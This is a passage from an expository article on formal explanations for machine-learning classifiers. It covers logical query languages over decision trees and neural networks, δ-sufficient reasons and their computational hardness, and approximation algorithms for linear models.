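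Small changes to the query give different explanations. Replacing y ≺ z with y ⊂ z, which means that z contains everything in y and more, gives a minimal sufficient reason. A user can also look for one reason that explains two decisions, or for a reason that does not contain one she has already seen. If the author who doubts her theorem excludes reasons that contain {fg, dtr}, she gets {fg, nf, na}, which doesn't depend on the theorem.

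### Tests on images and random trees

To use a SAT solver, the program translates a query into a propositional formula. It gives each feature of x three variables, for the values 0, 1 and ⊥. For AllPos(x), it adds a variable for each node of the tree, which must be true if some completion of x can reach that node, and then requires the variables for all rejecting leaves to be false. In the slides for a talk on this work, Arenas lists YalSAT for finding solutions and Kissat for proving that there are none.

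Arenas and colleagues tested the program on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They made each of the 784 pixels in an image either black or white and trained trees to recognise single digits. They admit that trees are an odd choice for images, but the images provide many features and make the explanations easy to see. For an image of a 1, the minimum sufficient reason was a slanted stripe of white pixels with black pixels around it. Adding one white pixel to an image of a 3 changed the answer. Inverting every pixel in an image of an 8 did not, which suggests that the tree had learned something other than the shape of an 8.

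The queries took seconds on trees trained on random data, even with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features. This test was more demanding than the one in 2021 because it included NP-hard queries, such as those for minimum sufficient reasons.

However, the program does not cover the whole language. The proof gives a polynomial-time algorithm for evaluating any formula that only compares partial instances, but its constant factors are too large for practical use. The authors know of no efficient general translation of these formulas for a SAT solver, so they wrote the translations needed for the paper's queries by hand. Users also have to build their queries into the program before compiling it, so they cannot yet type in new questions as the bank's analyst does.

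### Beyond yes/no features and trees

Yes/no features can stand in for numerical ones, because only the ranges that the tree or the query distinguishes matter. A tree that tests only whether someone's age is at most 16 or at most 24 treats a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old the same. If the query also mentions the age of 18, four age ranges matter, and four yes/no features can represent them exactly. Decision trees are still a popular choice for data in tables, such as loan applications, though an obvious objection is that trees over yes/no features have little in common with the neural networks behind today's best-known AI systems.

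*ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tree-based languages with two that work for any class of models on which AllPos and AllNeg take polynomial time. These classes include the deterministic and decomposable circuits of the previous section, and therefore also OBDDs and FBDDs. In the first language, also called ExplAIner, a user can write ∃ freely, but ∀ may range only over single feature values, of which there are at most 2n. She can combine the resulting formulas with "and", "or" and "not". As with Q-DT-FOIL, a program can check an answer with a fixed number of SAT calls. The second language, Opt-FOIL, adds the minimum operator, and a program can find answers to its queries with a polynomial number of SAT calls.

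ExplAIner can also express whether a feature is relevant, meaning that it appears in some minimal sufficient reason. Arenas and colleagues' formula looks for any sufficient reason, minimal or not, that stops being sufficient when the feature is removed. Such a reason exists exactly when the feature is relevant. This avoids stating minimality directly, which would mean switching quantifiers, from "there is a sufficient reason" to "every smaller set fails." With this formula, users can check directly for relevance, which Huang and Marques-Silva complained that SHAP scores can misrepresent.

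The meaning of a FOIL query does not depend on what is inside the model, so a user could ask the same questions about a neural network, but even AllPos is hard to evaluate on one. Compiling the network into a suitable circuit avoids this problem, when it can be done. For other networks, the 2021 paper left open "whether a logical language can effectively interact with intrinsically non-symbolic models" without losing provable correctness.

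Grohe, Standke and colleagues later compared two kinds of language for querying neural networks with real-valued inputs in *Query languages for neural networks* (2024). A black-box language can refer only to a network's inputs and outputs, while the white-box language FO(SUM) can also refer to its nodes and weights and add up weighted terms. For networks with a fixed number of layers, FO(SUM) can express every black-box query that uses only linear arithmetic. Adding access to nodes and weights resembles the step from FOIL to DT-FOIL, where access to the tree's nodes made evaluation easier.

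When networks can have any number of layers, FO(SUM) can express only trivial questions about their input-output behaviour, because it cannot repeat a calculation layer by layer. Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2026) added recursion to fix this in *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures*. One version of their language keeps every query within polynomial time. If the weights are not too large, it can express every question about the network's behaviour that has a polynomial-time algorithm. But they also prove that some very simple black-box queries are NP-complete, even for networks with a single input. Grohe's *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (2026) surveys both languages and traces them to work in logic from the 1990s.

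These results partly answer the open question. Logical languages for neural networks exist, and queries written in them have exact answers. But the theorems are about feedforward networks, which are much simpler than current language models. A polynomial-time algorithm can also still be far too slow for a network with billions of weights.

Arenas's own languages have another limitation, even for small trees. AllPos(x) is false if the model classifies even one completion of x as negative, however unlikely that completion is. In his slides, Arenas lists how to add probabilities to the framework as an open question.

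## Small explanations that hold with high probability

Sufficient reasons are as strict as AllPos, so even the shortest one can be very long. Subercaseaux and colleagues give the example of a linear model with 1,000 features. The first has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1 each, and the threshold is 1,250. For the instance with every feature at 1, the shortest sufficient reasons consist of the first feature and any 250 others. But if we fix only the first feature and set each of the rest by a coin flip, about 500 of them will be 1, twice as many as needed to reach the threshold. The model then accepts with probability above 0.999999, so fixing the other 250 features raises that probability by less than 0.000001.

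In 2021 Wäldchen and colleagues, and separately Izza and colleagues, proposed allowing a small share of exceptions. A δ-sufficient reason for an instance x under a model M is a partial instance y, with y ⊆ x, whose random completions z get the same answer as x with probability at least δ:

Pr[M(z) = M(x)] = (number of completions z of y with M(z) = M(x)) / 2ᵘ ≥ δ

Here u is the number of undefined features in y. The user chooses δ, and δ = 1 gives back the ordinary sufficient reason.

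For the conference paper with all four features, fixing fg gives a probability of 5/8, fixing fg and nf gives 3/4, and fixing fg and dtr gives 1. At δ = 0.6, {fg} is the minimum reason. At δ = 0.7, a minimum reason has two features, and both {fg, nf} and {fg, dtr} qualify.

### Why deleting features one at a time fails

Dropping features one at a time gives a minimal reason at δ = 1, because fixing another feature keeps a sufficient reason sufficient. This argument fails when δ is below 1, because fixing another feature can remove completions that the tree classifies the same way as the instance, and so lower the probability. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three features and the instance (1, 1, 1). The tree rejects the three instances with exactly two 1s and accepts the other five. The probability of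 acceptance is 1 with all three features fixed, 1/2 with two or one fixed, and 5/8 with none fixed.

At δ = 5/8, the program tries dropping each of the three features, gets a probability of 1/2 each time, and returns all three. This set is not minimal, because the empty set is also a 5/8-sufficient reason. But the empty set is hardly an explanation, because it shows only that the tree accepts most inputs. Users therefore need to set δ above the model's overall rate of giving the answer being explained, or they may get nothing useful.

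### Hardness for decision trees

Izza and colleagues had left open whether minimum or minimal δ-sufficient reasons for decision trees can be found in polynomial time. Arenas and colleagues proved that neither can be unless P = NP. Finding a minimum reason is hard for every fixed δ. The proof starts from the case δ = 1, which was already known to be hard, and puts copies of the hard tree behind extra tests that a random completion passes with probability close to δ.

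The result for minimal reasons is more surprising, since that task is easy at δ = 1. Its proof starts with the clique problem, which is to decide whether a graph has k vertices that are all joined to each other. Arenas and colleagues turn the graph into a list of clauses with one variable per vertex, and set every variable to 1. They then ask whether it is possible to make some variables undefined without lowering the expected number of true clauses.

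For a triangle with vertices a, b and c, and k = 3, the clauses for a are (¬a), (a ∨ ¬b) and (a ∨ ¬c), and b and c have three matching clauses each. With every variable at 1, six of the nine clauses are true. Making a undefined gains half a clause on average from (¬a) but loses half a clause from each of a's other two clauses, so the expected number of true clauses falls to 5.5. It stays at 5.5 with two undefined variables and returns to 6 with three. In a larger graph, further clauses penalise pairs of vertices that have no edge between them, so the expected number returns to its starting value only when the undefined variables form a clique of at least k vertices.

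The next step is to build a decision tree whose first tests, on new undefined features, lead to a randomly chosen clause. The tree accepts if that clause is true, so its probability of acceptance is the expected number of true clauses divided by the total number of clauses. It is therefore NP-hard to decide whether one can remove some features from a partial instance without lowering the probability of acceptance.

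Finally, Arenas and colleagues put this tree inside a larger one and choose δ to match the probability of the partial instance. A fast program for finding minimal reasons would then also solve the decision problem. Since δ depends on the tree, the proof doesn't cover a value fixed in advance, such as 0.95, and they leave that case open.

It also asks whether a program could at least find a reason close to the smallest size. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, proved that this is hard too. For any ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish these two cases for a tree with n features:

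- Some (1 − ε)-sufficient reason has at most n^ε features.
- Every ε-sufficient reason has at least n − n^ε features.

With n = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, the first case means that ten features give at least 75% certainty, and the second means that even 25% certainty requires 9,990 features. These numbers only show the scale, because the theorem is about what happens as n grows. The proof assumes that no algorithm solves the satisfiability problem in quasi-polynomial time, such as n^(log n), which is somewhat stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. Kozachinskiy needs the stronger assumption because the proof combines many copies of a smaller tree to widen the gap between the two cases, and the resulting tree has quasi-polynomial size.

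Explanations for people should be small, but that probably doesn't make them fast to find. The 2022 proofs also imply that finding minimum reasons is W[2]-hard in the size of the explanation, so computer scientists don't expect an algorithm whose running time is exponential only in that size.

### Easy trees and a SAT encoding

Arenas and colleagues found two restrictions that make the problem easier. The first is a bounded *split number*, which is the largest number of features that any node's subtree shares with the rest of the tree. If the split number stays below a fixed bound, a program can find minimum δ-sufficient reasons in polynomial time by working upwards from the leaves. At each node, it records the best probability it can reach for each number of fixed features and each choice of which shared features to fix.

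The conference tree tests each feature only once, so its split number is 0 and the program needs just one row per node. For the all-ones paper, the rows are:

| Subtree starting at | 0 features fixed | 1 fixed | 2 fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| na | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| nf | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| dtr | 5/8 | 1 | 1 |
| fg | 5/16 | 5/8 | 1 |

The program fills in the one-feature entry in the last row by comparing fixing fg, which gives 5/8, with fixing dtr, which gives 1/2. The row shows that one feature is enough for any δ up to 5/8 and that two features give certainty.

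The second restriction is monotonicity. A model is monotone if changing a 0 to a 1 never turns acceptance into rejection. The conference classifier is monotone, and so is a loan model in which a higher income never hurts the applicant. For monotone models, deleting features one at a time works again. Suppose the model accepts the instance. Dropping a feature with value 0 can't lower the probability of acceptance, so the program can always drop those. Fixing more of the features with value 1 can't lower it either, just as at δ = 1. The method takes polynomial time whenever counting accepted completions does, as it does for monotone trees and FBDDs. It is guaranteed to find only a minimal reason, since finding a minimum one is already hard for monotone trees at δ = 1.

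For other trees, Arenas and colleagues encode the problem as a formula for a SAT solver. At δ = 1, the formula only has to express which leaves a completion can reach, much as in their logical languages. For smaller δ, it also has to count completions. If a leaf is consistent with the fixed features, 2ʲ completions reach it, where j is the number of undefined features that the path to the leaf does *not* test. (The outline in the paper's main text mistakenly uses the number that the path does test.) The formula adds these powers of two with a Boolean circuit and compares the total with δ · 2ᵘ.

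Its size grows roughly with the square of the number of features times the number of nodes, which is 10 million for a tree with 100 features and 1,000 nodes. Subercaseaux and colleagues acknowledge that later methods, by Bounia and Koriche and by Izza and colleagues, find small explanations for trees much faster than this exact approach.

### An algorithm for linear models

For linear models, even computing the probability for a given set of features is #P-hard, so finding the exact size of the smallest δ-sufficient reason is intractable. Subercaseaux and colleagues therefore give an algorithm that returns a minimum δ*-sufficient reason for some δ* between δ − ε and δ + ε. They argue that a bank customer who wants 95% certainty won't mind getting 94.9997%, but will care about the length of the explanation. A bank that is legally required to guarantee 95% can set δ slightly higher, so that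 the whole range lies above 95%.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose δ* at random between δ − ε and δ + ε.
2. Give each feature a score equal to its weight, with a plus sign if its value supports the model's answer and a minus sign if it works against it. (For a feature with negative weight, use the size of the weight.)
3. Sort the features from highest to lowest score. The candidate of size k consists of the first k features.
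4. Find the smallest candidate that reaches δ* by binary search, estimating each probability from random completions.

The paper's five-feature example has weights (5, 1, −3, 2, −1), a threshold of 5 and the instance (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). The weighted sum is 6, so the model accepts the instance. The scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1, so feature 1 ranks first, followed by features 3 and 4.

| Features fixed | Probability of acceptance |
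|---|---|
| none | 1/4 |
| {1} | 1/2 |
| {1, 3} | 7/8 |
| {1, 3, 4} | 1 |

With δ = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, the algorithm first tries two features and estimates a probability near 7/8. It then tries one feature, but the probability is only about 1/2, which is too low, so it returns {1, 3}. No other pair exceeds 5/8.

Choosing δ* at random protects the algorithm from errors in its estimates. An error matters only if the true probability is very close to the threshold, which could happen with a fixed threshold but is unlikely with a random one, especially as the binary search makes only about log d comparisons for d features. The algorithm succeeds with probability 1 − γ and takes time proportional to d/(ε²γ²), apart from logarithmic factors. This is polynomial but can still be slow. With 500 features, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the formula gives hundreds of millions of random completions for each comparison,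 and Subercaseaux and colleagues describe these settings as computationally demanding.

The greedy choice works for linear models because each undefined feature adds its weight to the sum with probability 1/2, whatever the other features are. Fixing a feature with a higher score is therefore at least as good as fixing one with a lower score. No single ranking works for a tree, because the benefit of fixing a feature depends on which others are fixed, as in the triangle example. Computing the probability is easy for a tree, but finding the right set is hard. The difficulty is reversed for a linear model, where sampling gives a good enough estimate of the probability. Relaxing δ doesn't help with trees, because Kozachinskiy's result also rules out a fast algorithm for the relaxed problem.

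The relaxation also has a drawback for linear models. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that a tiny increase in δ can multiply the size of the smallest reason by almost √d. If such a jump falls within the chosen range, two runs of the algorithm could give explanations of very different lengths to the same customer.

A user who needs only a minimal reason can instead look for a reason from which no *single* feature can be removed, as Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva proposed in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023). In the 5/8 example, the full instance meets this condition but isn't minimal. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that this can't happen with linear models, even when each feature has its own probability of being 1. The reason is much the same as for monotone models, since each feature of a linear model pushes the answer in only one direction.

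### What a random completion leaves out

Most of these results assume yes/no features that are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The probability is therefore a share of all possible combinations, including ones that never occur in practice. Subercaseaux and colleagues say a 0.95-sufficient reason for a rejected loan means that 95% of applicants with that profile would also be turned down. That is true only if all combinations of the remaining features are equally common among applicants. If 10% of conference papers had a deep result, fixing fg would give a probability of 0.325 instead of 0.625.

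The hardness results still hold for methods that must handle any distribution, because this simple distribution is a special case. But the greedy algorithm for linear models can fail when features have different probabilities. For example, if 90% of papers follow the guidelines, fixing dtr gives a probability of 0.9 and fixing fg gives only 0.625, even though fg has the higher score. Subercaseaux and colleagues think unequal probabilities will need new techniques.

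### Weights instead of sets of features

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) call the algorithm for linear models "the main positive result to date" on probabilistic explanations. They propose a different kind of explanation, a linear function with at most k non-zero weights whose value at the instance equals the model's output. It shows how much each feature contributed and also works for models that output a number. In their example, a customer gets an interest rate of 8% because her low debt took 3 points off the rate and her short credit history added 11.

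Such an explanation has a low *relevance error* if the model gives similar outputs on other inputs with the same weighted sum. Finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is extremely hard for neural networks (it is NP^PP-hard, a class of difficulty that combines search with counting). Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise the *fidelity error*, which measures how poorly the linear function predicts the model's outputs on random inputs near the instance. They prove that the relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ times the fidelity error, where k is the number of weights and a larger σ keeps the random inputs closer to the instance. With five weights, the factor is 32 for uniformly random inputs (σ = 0) but only about 1.3 for σ = 3.

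Their two algorithms only need to query the model, so they work for any neural network. In experiments, both had lower relevance errors than LIME and MAPLE, two established methods for fitting simple models around an instance. However, the guarantee is weak if no short linear function fits the model well. Each feature in the random inputs is still changed independently, so the inputs can be just as unrealistic as random completions.

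### Reasons for a model's overall behaviour

Other researchers have found that the problem becomes easier when the explanation is for the whole model instead of one decision. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study *global* δ-sufficient reasons, which are sets of features rather than feature values. The probability is now that two random inputs with the same values for those features get the same answer. For the three-feature tree from the 5/8 example, the two versions compare as follows:

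| Number of features fixed | For the instance (1, 1, 1) | Global |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5/8 | 17/32 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 18/32 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 20/32 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Fixing another feature never lowers the global probability, so deleting features one at a time gives a minimal reason. For decision trees with independent features, this takes polynomial time. Bassan and colleagues extend the result to any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks, if the inputs come from a fixed data set.

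In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) object that a data set covers only a tiny part of the input space, so the result may miss how features interact elsewhere. Their algorithm covers all inputs and only needs to query the model, but it assumes that features are independent. It finds a set of at most k features whose global probability is within ε of the best possible. The time bound grows with (ck/ε)ᵏ, where c is the largest number of values a feature can take. For yes/no features with k = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is 10 billion. Global reasons also can't replace reasons for single decisions, because a rejected applicant wants to know which of her own details led to the rejection.
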